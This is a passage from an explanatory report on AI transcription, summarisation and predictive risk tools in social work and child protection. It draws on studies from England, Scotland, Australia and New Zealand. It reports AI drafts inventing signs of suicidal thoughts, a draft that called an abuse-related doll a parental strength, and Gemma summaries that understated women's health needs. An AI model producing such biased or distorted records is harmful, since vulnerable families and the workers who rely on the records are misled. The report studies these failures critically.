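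The Ada Lovelace Institute has wider evidence. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, across 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English organisation that advises on care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Some workers could finish at five for the first time in years.

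The time that workers save does not necessarily go to families. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one interviewee used the saved time to build better relationships with people, while another saw four times as many people a month. One manager wanted to test whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. Bruff found that social workers in a council that had bought the tool to clear a backlog were disappointed, because they were getting through more cases but still working long hours and having hurried conversations.

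The drafts also contained mistakes. One listed signs of suicidal thoughts in a person who had never mentioned them, and the social worker caught the error before it reached the file. Other drafts had wrong names or "gibberish", and one child's file included an irrelevant conversation about a cat. Interviews can't establish how often such errors occur, and most councils measured time saved rather than the quality of the records. None of the interviewees believed they had missed errors in their own work, but some had seen likely errors in their colleagues' records. So at least some social workers are probably missing more errors than they realise.

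The more carefully workers check a draft, the less time the tool saves. Suppose a case note takes 40 minutes to write by hand. A worker who skims the tool's draft for two minutes saves 38 minutes, while one who compares every line with what she remembers might need 35 and save only five. Bruff's interviewees ranged from those who took two minutes to those who went through line by line and saved no time. A council that reports large savings may therefore have staff who check less.

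Bruff heard that drafts were poor when large families talked over each other or conversations took place in hospitals. Research suggests that transcription also works less well for people with some accents or speech impediments. A worker who relies on the transcript may therefore have the least reliable record of a family argument, or of a mother speaking her second language.

### Silence, tone and thinking on paper

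Even a perfect transcript contains only words. If a girl glances at her mother before every answer, the transcript includes her answers but not the glance. It may also leave out a long pause before "fine" or the smell of the kitchen.

The tool could nevertheless help a worker notice such things. Both Morgan's staff and the Ada interviewees felt more present in conversations when they did not have to take notes. A worker who is looking at the girl instead of a laptop is more likely to see the glance, though she must then add it to a draft that already looks complete. When a person did not want to be recorded, some workers dictated their own account to the tool in the car after the visit. This loses the person's exact words but can include everything the worker saw. A worker could both record the conversation and dictate an account afterwards, although nobody seems to have compared the resulting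 records.

Being recorded can also change what people say. Some interviewees described children who were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews. In Dumfries and Galloway, the people who refused to be recorded were parents and carers. Morgan thinks children may go along with recording because they feel less able to refuse.

The drafts often had the wrong tone. Social workers found them "very academic and very formal", and one called the way a tool referred to children "horrific". If a boy says "Mum goes funny when she drinks" and the draft records "maternal alcohol misuse", a later reader learns less about what he has seen. But a transcript can preserve a child's words better than handwritten notes. Morgan can ask the tool for someone's exact words on a subject, which a note-taker could provide only by using shorthand.

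Some social workers worried that the tools would take away their professional judgement and their own voice. A worker who writes an assessment has to decide what matters and how the facts fit together, and she may discover a gap in her reasoning while trying to finish a sentence. Correcting a fluent draft requires less of this thinking. New workers might lose the most, much as Gillingham feared that Queensland's checklists would keep novices from learning to assess families for themselves.

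Many workers, however, already had too little time to think on paper. Morgan recalls that his notes grew shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time. Bruff says the change from writing records to checking them is very big and that nobody yet understands its effects. A council could measure these effects by having some workers write their assessments and others edit drafts, then asking both groups to explain their decisions without the document in front of them.

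### The same notes about a man and a woman

Workers also use language models to summarise long files, and a summary can mislead by what it leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether summaries changed when only the person's gender did. If *x* is everything else in the notes, a fair tool should satisfy

*P*(*S*ᵂ = *s* | *x*) = *P*(*S*ᴹ = *s* | *x*) for every summary *s*,

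where *S*ᵂ is the summary when the notes describe a woman and *S*ᴹ the summary when they describe a man.

Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records for 2010 to 2020 and used a language model to make a gender-swapped copy of each. Software then checked that the two versions matched sentence by sentence, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

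Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table gives counts from Gemma's summaries.

| Words used | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

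The overall gaps in the use of health terms are modest, about 5 percent for physical health and 8 percent for mental health. The counts include six summaries of each text, so they contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. But some pairs of summaries differed starkly. From the same notes, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and an 84-year-old woman as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". A manager deciding whom to visit first could easily put the man ahead.

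These differences arose mainly because the models left things out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the notes. This suggests that the models rarely invented diagnoses, but the search would not have caught an invented event or remark. A worker who knows the woman would probably notice a false diagnosis, but "health complications" is true, so it gives the worker no reason to check the notes.

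The study did not test whether anyone received less care as a result. To keep the pairs comparable, Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence, where a person's gender may affect a summary most. The results apply only to the models tested, and both 2024 models were small versions, with 8 billion parameters for Llama 3 and 7 billion for Gemma. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, Rickman says that the research found problems with one model and that all such systems need testing. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's response that Gemma was already in its third generation. A newer model may well do better, but a council can't assume so, because Gemma did worse than models five years older. Rickman published the code, so a council could run the same test on its own tool.

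### ChatGPT and 581 social workers

A language model can also give an opinion about a case. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with 581 English social workers on 12 real referrals that one council had received in 2020. Each referral came with questions about what the council would do in response and what kind of plan the child would be on within 12 weeks, plus three more specific questions, such as whether the father would be arrested. ChatGPT and the social workers gave each possible answer a probability from 0 to 100 percent.

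Because the council's files showed what had happened next, Wilkins and Benett could measure accuracy instead of agreement. They used the Brier score,

BS = (1/*N*) Σₜ Σᵢ (*f*ₜᵢ − *o*ₜᵢ)²,

where *N* is the number of questions, *f*ₜᵢ is the probability given to answer *i* of question *t*, and *o*ₜᵢ is 1 if that answer proved correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose a worker gives 60 percent to an assessment, 12 percent to no action, 2 percent to emergency removal and 26 percent to something else, and the council carries out an assessment. The score is 0.4² + 0.12² + 0.02² + 0.26², or about 0.24. (The paper's own version of this example adds the three wrong answers together before squaring and gets 0.32, so the published scores may be somewhat higher than the formula would give.)

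ChatGPT scored 0.42 and the average social worker 0.49 (lower is better), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). By the paper's count, ChatGPT did better on 11 of the 12 referrals, though the printed scores for one of those are equal. Neither did very well, since someone who knew nothing and assigned equal probabilities would score about 0.60 under the formula.

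Three features of the test complicate the comparison. Nobody told the social workers that their probabilities for a question should add up to 100 percent, so some may have been less accurate because of arithmetic, not poor judgement. Nine of the 12 referrals led to an assessment, which gave an advantage to anyone who routinely expects one. Many questions were about what the council would do, such as whether it would call a strategy meeting, rather than whether the child would come to harm.

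Averaging the social workers' scores also gives a different result from scoring their average forecast. If one worker gives an event a 90 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, their average forecast of 60 percent can never score worse than the average of their two scores, and it usually scores better. A language model trained on the writing of many people may benefit from something like this averaging. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with the pooled forecast of several social workers.

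The result also comes from an old model. ChatGPT 3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model when Wilkins and Benett submitted their paper in July 2024, and far stronger ones have appeared since. Their study is the only direct comparison of a language model with social workers in the National Children's Advocacy Center's April 2026 bibliography, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare*, though the Center warns that the list may be incomplete. Other research also uses older models. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, published in 2026, tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 180 written cases involving suicide or self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. A stronger model might forecast better, but it would still be limited by how little information a short referral contains.

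### Someone has already chosen the facts

One of the 12 referrals shows the difficulty. A community mental health nurse referred an 11-year-old boy, whom the researchers call Aadesh, because his uncle was taking drugs and probably selling them in the family home. The nurse had spoken to the boy's mother, who was afraid of the uncle. But the nurse also wrote that the children "must be witnessing domestic violence" and would probably be scared of him. The nurse was inferring this, as the referral contains nothing from the children. ChatGPT and the social workers started from the nurse's account. A social worker who visited might have found the children terrified, or learned that they spent most evenings at a neighbour's.

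Researchers select the facts even more deliberately when they invent a case. For *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' decision-making*, senior social workers wrote four cases about adults, each one page long, with 22 to 32 sentences containing relevant cues. This is a sensible way to test how people weigh evidence, but someone who reads a sentence like "She glanced at her mother before each answer" does not have to notice the glance or realise that it might matter. If a language model and a social worker then reach the same conclusion, they have weighed the same facts alike, but the test has left out the worker's task of noticing which facts matter during a home visit.

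A language model can also misread a fact it has been given. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a child. *When AI thinks for humans, children die*, an article by the Safe & Together Institute, which campaigns on domestic abuse, reports that the draft listed a doll the father had used for sexual purposes as a "notable strength" of the parents. An experienced social worker would have recognised the doll as evidence of abuse. This was an early model, and one draft can't show how often such mistakes occur, but it does show that a model can misinterpret a fact even when the text includes the context.

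Agreement with social workers is also not a very demanding standard, because they often disagree with each other. *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making* (2025) found an inter-rater reliability of 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. About a quarter of the variation in ratings came from some raters being consistently stricter than others. A model could therefore match one social worker closely and still disagree with another.

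A language model can also give different answers when the same request is worded differently. Wilkins and Benett put each question to ChatGPT only once, so they could not measure this. The researchers who tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet tried several wordings first and then used the one that worked best. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a busy social worker won't have compared different wordings before asking a question.

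Better evidence on wording comes from outside social work. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared the estimates of four models, including GPT-5, with survey answers from 90 societies on how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. All four models underestimated how much societies differ with each of three versions of the request. But the wording did affect individual answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about students instead of people in general, its estimates for each behaviour had an average correlation across societies of only 0.73 with its estimates for people in general.

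Writing the prompt in the family's language may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared prompts in nine languages and found that the language explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in how acceptable a model rated the conduct in moral dilemmas. In the norms study, none of the four models reproduced a difference between societies that the survey had found, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Neither study tested child protection cases, but they give a worker reason to doubt a model's account of what is normal in a particular community, especially one whose norms are far from the average.

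### Rules for the worker who signs the record

Councils and suppliers generally make the social worker responsible for correcting the tool's drafts. Professional Social Work reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that workers could face professional or legal consequences for a tool's mistakes. Bruff found little guidance on what a proper check involves. The institute wants regulators and councils to agree on common rules and make clear who is accountable.

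Existing advice is mostly general. Iriss, a Scottish charity that works with social services, says practitioners need training in AI, agencies need clear policies, and AI should support social workers' decisions instead of automating them. Scotland's code of practice for social workers already requires accurate records, however they are produced. Morgan said at the webinar in February 2026 that a national AI policy framework for health and social care was due in March. He thought at least 25 Scottish councils were already using transcription tools.

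Rules on where workers may use the tools vary. Some councils in the Ada study had banned them from statutory work, while others encouraged workers to use them for it. Some police forces would not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children, and in health care the rules for medical devices apply to them. A social worker meeting a police officer and a nurse about the same child may therefore have to work out whose rules apply. Kirwan writes in *Ban imposed on generative AI by Australian child protection services* that Victoria responded to its court report by banning generative AI in child protection.

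The people being recorded also care whether someone checks the record. Jed Meers of the University of York told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool wrote the summary, and only one of these mentioned that the social worker checked it. When the check wasn't mentioned, ratings fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness. When it was, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers knew only that the social worker had checked the summary, not how thoroughly.

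## Aboriginal and Māori families: whose norms the tool applies

A boy in Queensland sleeps at his aunt's house from Monday to Thursday, at his grandmother's on Friday, and at his mother's most weekends. An investigator from outside his community may describe this as "unstable living arrangements", while one from within it may write that he has three homes. Queensland Child Safety advises its workers in *Cultural differences in child rearing practices* that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people may belong to several households, with adults and children moving between them.

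A worker can't tell from the list of nights which investigator is right. The worker would have to ask whether each adult expects the boy, who decides where he sleeps, and whether anyone would notice if he didn't arrive. The Australian Centre for Child Protection's evidence brief *Child protection risk assessment and Australian First Nations families* attributes part of the problem to risk assessments that often reflect "Eurocentric, middle-class norms".

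### One item with two meanings

Statisticians call an item measurement invariant if it relates to the underlying risk in the same way in every group. If *X* is the answer to the item, θ the child's true risk and *G* the child's group, the condition is

*P*(*X* = *x* | θ, *G* = *g*) = *P*(*X* = *x* | θ) for every answer *x* and group *g*.

Two children in equal danger should therefore be equally likely to get the points, whichever community they come from. A group can still have higher scores on average if more of its children are in danger.

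Suppose a checklist adds 2 points if a child slept in three or more homes last month, and an office flags every child with at least 5 points. The office uses the checklist in two communities, each with 100 referred children, 20 of them in danger. In both communities, the other items alone give 5 or more points to 10 of the children in danger and 8 of the safe ones. They give 3 or 4 points to the other 10 in danger and 24 of the safe ones, and fewer to the remaining safe children.

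In the first community, children move around mainly when their care breaks down, and half of the children in danger have moved, compared with one in eight of those who are safe. In the second community, half of all children move between relatives, whether or not they are in danger.

| Children flagged | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| **In danger, without the item** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
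| **In danger, with the item** | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| **Safe, without the item** | 8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| **Safe, with the item** | 11 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

In the first community, the item finds five more children in danger and causes three more false alarms. In the second, it finds five more and causes 12 more false alarms, the same result the office could expect from drawing lots among the children with 3 or 4 points.

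The office could see this fault only if it knew which children were in danger, but it has only records, which can hide the fault. If investigators in the second community mistake moving between relatives for neglect and open new cases because of it, the item will predict new cases there too.

### How Queensland's form rated Indigenous children

Queensland's risk form had no item about sleeping at relatives' homes, but it divided carers into a "primary" and a "secondary" parent, which is an awkward fit for a boy with three homes. Jenkins and Tilbury found that 21 of the form's 28 items applied significantly more often to Indigenous children, who made up 35 percent of the children studied. Some of the largest differences concerned the family's past dealings with the state. For example, 62.0 percent of Indigenous children had two or more previous investigations, compared with 43.2 percent of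 other children.

All 21 items were more closely associated with race than with a new investigation, and Jenkins and Tilbury concluded that this made them too discriminatory to use. But this comparison does not test measurement invariance, because an item can be much more common in one group and still mean the same thing in both. A direct test would examine how well each item predicted new investigations for Indigenous children and other children separately, but Jenkins and Tilbury report those associations only for all children together.

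They did show that the items accounted for only part of the difference between the groups. Indigenous children had new investigations at 1.43 times the rate of other children, and still at 1.24 times the rate after adjustment for all 28 items. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the results of the ratings for each group.

| | Indigenous children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| **New investigation within 12 months** | 28.0% | 20.5% |
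| **Rated high, among those with a new investigation** | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| **Rated high, among those without one** | 48.9% | 31.7% |
| **New investigation, among those rated high** | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| **New investigation, among those rated low or moderate** | 22.8% | 18.3% |

The higher rate of false alarms for Indigenous children is usually cited as evidence that the form was biased against them. At the same rating, Indigenous children were also more likely than others to have a new investigation. If new investigations measure harm, the form understated the danger to Indigenous children. But new investigations may instead measure how closely the agency watches a family. In that case, the agency watched Indigenous families more closely, and a high rating encourages it to watch them more closely still.

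Some inequality in false alarms would remain even if the form worked equally well for both groups. Let *b* be the share of children who have the outcome, *d* the share of those whom the form rates high, and *v* the share of high ratings that prove correct. Then

false alarm rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *d*.

If *v* and *d* were the same for everyone, the difference in *b* alone would make the false alarm rate 1.5 times as high for Indigenous children. Developers can adjust a form to equalise the false alarm rates, but then *v* or *d* will differ between the groups.

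Jenkins and Tilbury argue that new cut-offs could not have fixed the form, because its items relate to new investigations differently in the two groups. But their results are stronger evidence of a difference in the groups' overall rates of new investigations than of differences in how individual items work.

Workers' discretion did not correct the imbalance. The department had told them to apply a "cultural lens" to every SDM form and to consider colonisation, disadvantage and different ways of raising children. When the form recommended intervention, they opened a case for 37.1 percent of Indigenous children and 38.9 percent of others, a difference that chance could explain. When it recommended closure, they still opened a case for 6.3 percent of Indigenous children and 5.2 percent of others. Some may have thought hard about culture and still reached the same decision. But under the instruction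 they had no way to adjust the score to reflect what they knew about a community, and an investigator from outside the community may not have known enough to try.

### Family is Culture and the change in New South Wales

In 2016 the government of New South Wales commissioned Professor Megan Davis to find out why so many Aboriginal children were in care. Her team reviewed the cases of 1,144 Aboriginal children who had entered care in 2015–16. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Family is Culture response progress report* (2021), the review made 125 recommendations about services and more than 3,000 others. In *Family is Culture Review Report*, Davis (2019) wrote that due diligence was "not always afforded to the Aboriginal families" in the system. Because the team studied only children who had entered care, it could document poor decisions to remove a child but not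 how often workers left a child in danger.

Aboriginal organisations also wanted the state to abandon SDM. AbSec, which represents Aboriginal child and family organisations in New South Wales, objected that the state still relied on it after Queensland had dropped a similar tool. The National Indigenous Times' *Indigenous groups urge reform of NSW child protection system* reports that Karly Warner, head of the Aboriginal Legal Service, called for the state to scrap SDM in February 2024. The same article reports that the charity Anglicare, in a decision not based on a score, had refused to assess a baby's Aboriginal aunt as a long-term carer because she was in a same-sex relationship, and wanted a non-Indigenous couple to adopt the baby.

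The Family Based Assessment, which replaced the risk form in September 2024, covers much the same topics. But its 13 questions have no weights and produce no risk level, according to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *An interim approach to assessing risk in child protection* (2024). They cover any adult who cares for the child, so a worker can include an aunt or grandmother, and they prompt the worker to consider the family's strengths and network. The worker then decides whether the child is "in need of care and protection". If not, the department must stop working with the family.

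If the points are removed, three homes no longer automatically add to a total. But a worker can still judge three homes to be unstable, and a pattern in such judgements will be harder to notice. Jenkins and Tilbury could count the false alarms in Queensland because the form recorded a rating for every child.

The department now states in *Keeping Aboriginal children with their families* that SDM "had cultural bias". Aboriginal children make up about 7.8 percent of the state's children and 46.1 percent of those in out-of-home care. The rate in care fell from 50.3 per 1,000 Aboriginal children in 2019 to 45.1 in June 2025, while the target for 2031 implies about 28. Nine months of the new assessment is too short to show whether it contributed to the fall.

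### New Zealand's model for newborns

In 2012 New Zealand's government proposed using official records to score newborn babies, which would have singled out families before anyone had reported them. Local Children's Teams would then have offered support to families above a threshold. University of Auckland researchers had already built a model for children whose families had contact with the benefit system before the child was two. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable children*, this group included 83 percent of all children with a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five.

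The Ministry of Social Development's *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) then extended the model to about 94 percent of newborns. The main predictors were older siblings' contact with child protection, the parents' own contact with it as children, and time on benefits. The models reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 for predicting a finding of maltreatment by age two. That is far higher than the 0.76 in the Colorado trial, probably in part because newborns as a whole differ more from one another than already reported children do.

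The tool made many errors despite its high AUC. If the ministry had referred the highest-scoring 5 percent of children born in 2007, it would have referred 3,114 children. By age five, 951 of these had a finding of maltreatment and 2,163 did not. Another 2,057 children with findings would not have been referred.

The model did not use ethnicity, but it would have placed about 11 percent of Māori babies above the threshold, compared with fewer than 3 percent of others. Calculated from the ministry's tables, the false alarm rate by age five was roughly 8 percent for Māori children and 2 percent for the rest. Yet the referred Māori children were somewhat more likely to have a later finding (33 percent, compared with about 26 percent). Queensland's ratings showed the same pattern and raise the same question about what the official findings measure.

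Māori children made up 69 percent of the 3,000 children with the highest scores and 61 percent of those with maltreatment findings by age two. The ministry showed that it could make the two shares match, with no notable loss of accuracy, by fitting separate models and referring children from each in proportion to known maltreatment. But matching the official findings would not help if investigators were quicker to make findings against Māori parents. Officials could not avoid this problem by predicting hospital admissions for maltreatment-related injuries instead, because these were too rare and the models predicted them poorly.

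### The Māori review

The ministry also commissioned a Māori ethical review. In *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-Born Children*, Blank, Cram and colleagues (2013) suggested that targeting could direct more help to Māori, whereas services for everyone can favour low-risk families. The reviewers included Rhema Vaithianathan, who had led the work on the original model.

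The model's benefit depended on help being available to families. The reviewers estimated that it would classify about 2,000 Māori babies a year as high risk, enough to occupy every Māori worker available for preventive services and leave none for other Māori newborns. They wanted the ministry to identify the gaps in services first, since families would otherwise bear the stigma of a high score without receiving any help.

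They also warned of "hyper-vigilance", in which a family with a high score sees more professionals, who are then more likely to notice maltreatment. The extra attention helps if a child is being hurt, but does harm if it leads to a false accusation. Most flagged families would have no finding of maltreatment by the time the child was five, and Māori families would bear more than their share of the unnecessary monitoring.

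Cindy Blackstock, an Indigenous scholar and advocate for children in Canada, reviewed an early version of Blank and colleagues' paper. In *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling*, Blackstock (2013) agreed that finding families early was worthwhile, but noted that the model left out protective factors such as a strong cultural identity. She also warned that child welfare services often treat structural problems as parents' failings. For example, if a mother can afford only a damp, overcrowded flat, a worker may record neglect when the family needs a better home. Blackstock asked why the government should not simply direct help to families in deep poverty. Blank and colleagues replied that the model used more information than poverty, which might not distinguish families well enough by itself.

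### "Not on my watch"

The ministry next proposed a two-year observational study to see whether babies with high scores came to harm. It would have covered 60,000 children born in 2015, according to Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. In July 2015 the public learned that Anne Tolley, the social development minister, had stopped the study. Her comment on the briefing papers began "Not on my watch!" and objected to treating children as "lab rats", the Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reported.

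Tolley thought the proposal meant suspending protection for the children to test the model. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, write that the ministry did not intend this. Observing children while ordinary services continued would not have made them less safe than they were without the model. But officials would have had a list of the babies they thought most likely to be hurt and would not have acted on it. RNZ (2015) reported that Vaithianathan, too, did not understand the "wait-and-watch" approach.

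Testing the model on past records avoids that difficulty, because nobody can still act on the scores. The ministry turned to this method when it considered predictive modelling for children who had already been reported. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* describes a simulated intake office that would work on historical cases before any decision about a live trial. Later child welfare reforms provided for agencies to share families' personal information for predictive modelling. The government announced a privacy, human rights and ethics framework in response to concerns about discrimination.

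### Changing the items, the model or the people who decide

Developers could rewrite the items. A form could ask whether an adult who has agreed to care for the child knows where the child is tonight, instead of counting homes. That would matter in any community. Protective items are harder to write. If "strong ties to culture" lowered the score, an outsider would have to judge how Māori a family was. Blank and colleagues stress that Māori families differ widely in their ties to tribes and traditions, so the item could penalise parents whom the state had removed as children and who had lost touch with their relatives as a result.

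Separate validation would reveal differences that an overall figure hides. *Youth crime prediction tools fall short for Aboriginal children* (Murdock, 2025) describes a study in which models that predict young people's contact with the justice system in New South Wales were up to 22 percent less accurate for Aboriginal young people. But validation against official records cannot reveal bias in those records.

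A developer who finds a difference between groups can also constrain the model to reduce it. Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, did this with recent New Zealand data. The original models would have referred 77 to 78 percent of the reported Māori children for further action. Constraints reduced false alarms for Māori children, but the model then missed more of those with later concerns and was less well calibrated between groups. The constrained model still identified 80 percent of the Māori children with later concerns, compared with 70 percent under existing decisions, but it wrongly flagged 52 percent of those without later concerns, compared with 43 percent.

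Indigenous data governance would give the community authority over which records an agency links, what the model predicts, who sees the scores, and whether to use a model at all. Blackstock bases this claim to authority on self-determination and on free, prior and informed consent. Blank and colleagues suggested either including Māori members in the project's governing groups or having a separate Māori body oversee the tool, and they wanted iwi (tribes) to be able to validate its findings. Under the Māori ethical framework they used, best practice required Māori governance and control, which they thought unobtainable while a government department ran the tool. The department can still use a model if its advisers object.

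A Māori authority might choose a different target for the tool. Blank and colleagues imagined one that found families who needed stronger connections to their whānau (extended family) and other support, instead of families likely to harm a child. Existing records may hold little about such connections, so the authority would probably have to collect new information. Parents would need a reason to trust the authority with that information.

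New South Wales is working with Aboriginal partners on a new way to assess safety, and has added panels with Aboriginal members to its decision-making. Community groups called Aboriginal Community Controlled Mechanisms also check whether local child protection work is culturally appropriate. SNAICC (2019), the national body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, saw promise in such mechanisms but expected that efforts to keep families together would remain inadequate without an Aboriginal-led service system.

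Family-led decision-making goes further by bringing relatives into the decision. The aunt can explain the boy's week before anyone calls it unstable. *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Family-Led Decision-Making* (2026), an evidence review that SNAICC commissioned, supports the approach when Indigenous people lead it. SNAICC adds that it works best when it is adequately funded and starts early, not just when removal is imminent, and lists underfunding and gatekeeping among the barriers.

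Relatives know things that a caseworker does not know and a database does not record, but they may disagree or have reasons to keep quiet. A grandmother who would never criticise her son to the agency that once took her brother might tell a meeting of relatives that her grandson is unsafe at his father's house, though she may keep quiet if her son is there.

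## Moving a risk tool to another county or country

When an agency takes a risk tool from another county or country, the families, the law and the records may all differ from those its developers worked with. Even in two communities served by the same office, a week spent between three homes can mean different things. Statisticians call such differences dataset shift. An agency needs to know which form of shift it faces, because a fix for one form may not work for another.

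### What changes with place

Suppose a model uses recorded facts *X* to predict an outcome *Y*, such as removal. The mix of families, *P*(*X*), can change while everything else stays the same. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, trained models on Danish referrals to predict removal within four months. Their best model using only facts that caseworkers could legally see had an AUC of 0.859 across all the test referrals and 0.816 among children the agency already knew. Removal followed 4.7 percent of the referrals about known children and 0.65 percent of the others, so the higher AUC partly reflects how easy it is to rank known children above new ones. In a county where nearly every referral concerns a known family, the AUC would be lower even if the model worked exactly as before.

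The base rate, *P*(*Y*), can also differ, and so can the link between the facts and the outcome, *P*(*Y* | *X*). Suppose teachers in one county call the hotline only about serious worries, while the next county tells its teachers to report every unexplained absence. Three earlier referrals are a sign of danger in the first county, but in the second they may only mean that a child often misses school.

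Records may also mean something different in another county or country. In Allegheny County, the target is removal by court order within two years. In the Danish study, it is removal during the four months that the law allows for an investigation. A Japanese child guidance centre can take a child into temporary custody on its own authority. A translator might call all three "removal", but models trained on them would predict different official acts.

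### The same tool at two base rates

A tool's sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of children without the outcome whom it does not flag. Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 85 percent is used on 10,000 children in each of two counties.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| **Children with the outcome** | 1,000 | 300 |
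| **Correctly flagged** | 800 | 240 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 1,350 | 1,455 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 37% | 14% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate,

share correct = (sensitivity × *b*) / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

More than one in three flags are correct in the first county, but only about one in seven are in the second. An investigator could easily conclude that the second county had bought a worse tool or installed it badly.

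The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the second county. Whether they do depends on why the base rate is lower there. If the second county has fewer families with long histories, but families with the same history face the same risk in both places, the model will give more low scores there and a predicted risk of 20 percent will still be accurate. If families in the two counties have similar records but the second county's judges order fewer removals, the model's probabilities will be too high and someone will have to correct them.

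### Recalibrating, retraining or starting again

Recalibration corrects the probabilities without touching the weights inside the model. The agency takes its own recent cases, compares the predicted probability *p* with what happened, and fits a corrected probability *p*′:

log[*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = *a* + *c* × log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

The number *a* moves every prediction up or down. The number *c* spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Pulling them together helps if the model's high scores are too high and its low scores too low.

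If only the base rate differs, and children with the outcome look the same in both places' records, then *c* is 1 and *a* is the difference between the two base rates on the same logarithmic scale. For a move from 10 percent to 3 percent, *a* is about −1.28. A child with a predicted risk of 20 percent in the first county would have a predicted risk of 6.5 percent in the second.

As long as *c* is positive, recalibration does not change the children's ranking, so the AUC stays the same. Nor would it raise the 14 percent in the table. It would only correct the software's figure of 37 percent, so the county could decide whether to investigate seven families to find one or set a higher threshold and miss more children.

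The model needs retraining when the link between the facts and the outcome changes. If earlier referrals are a weak sign of danger in the new county, the model ranks the boy who hates school above children in more trouble, and no choice of *a* and *c* can reverse their order. Refitting the weights on local records can reverse it if there are enough records.

Retraining fails where the local outcome the model is trained to predict is the wrong one. Suppose the second county avoids court by persuading parents to let a child live with relatives, and does not record this as a removal. A model retrained there will rate parents who give in as low risk, because their children never appear in the removal figures. More data would only reinforce this error. The county would have to define another target, such as one that counted both removals and informal moves, and might first have to start recording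 the informal moves.

### Allegheny's design in Colorado and California

Allegheny County's screening tool has been the main model for others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and in three Colorado counties, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas. In Douglas County, at least, the developers kept the Allegheny tool's design, scale and target but fitted new weights. They lacked Allegheny's linked health and human services records, but had data from Colorado's statewide child welfare system and its public benefits records.

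Vaithianathan and colleagues trained the Douglas County model on records from eleven counties, including Douglas. The data set had 221,519 rows, one for each child on each referral between January 2015 and September 2016. Pooling gave the model far more removals to learn from than Douglas, a rich suburb, could have supplied alone. The cut-offs between scores also come from the whole pool, so each score covers 5 percent of the pool's referrals. Families in Douglas County are typically at lower risk, so its teams see more low scores than high ones.

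The builders measured accuracy and calibration on held-back records from the Denver area as a whole. A model can be well calibrated for the whole area but not for Douglas County, because the much larger number of Denver records can hide errors in the county's. The county's own past referrals offer a rougher check. Workers had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3 percent of those screened in entered care within two years. Among the children with a score of 20 whom workers had screened out, 27 percent did. Outcomes at the lowest and highest scores therefore differ widely in Douglas County too, but this does not show how well the model ranks the many children in between. Some of these referrals were probably also among the training records, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

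Grimon and Mills's trial, which took place in Larimer County according to the Allegheny summary, provides better evidence. Access to the score there seems to have reduced children's hospital visits. A county can evidently borrow Allegheny's design and do some good with it, at least if it also pays for a new model and for someone to check the results.

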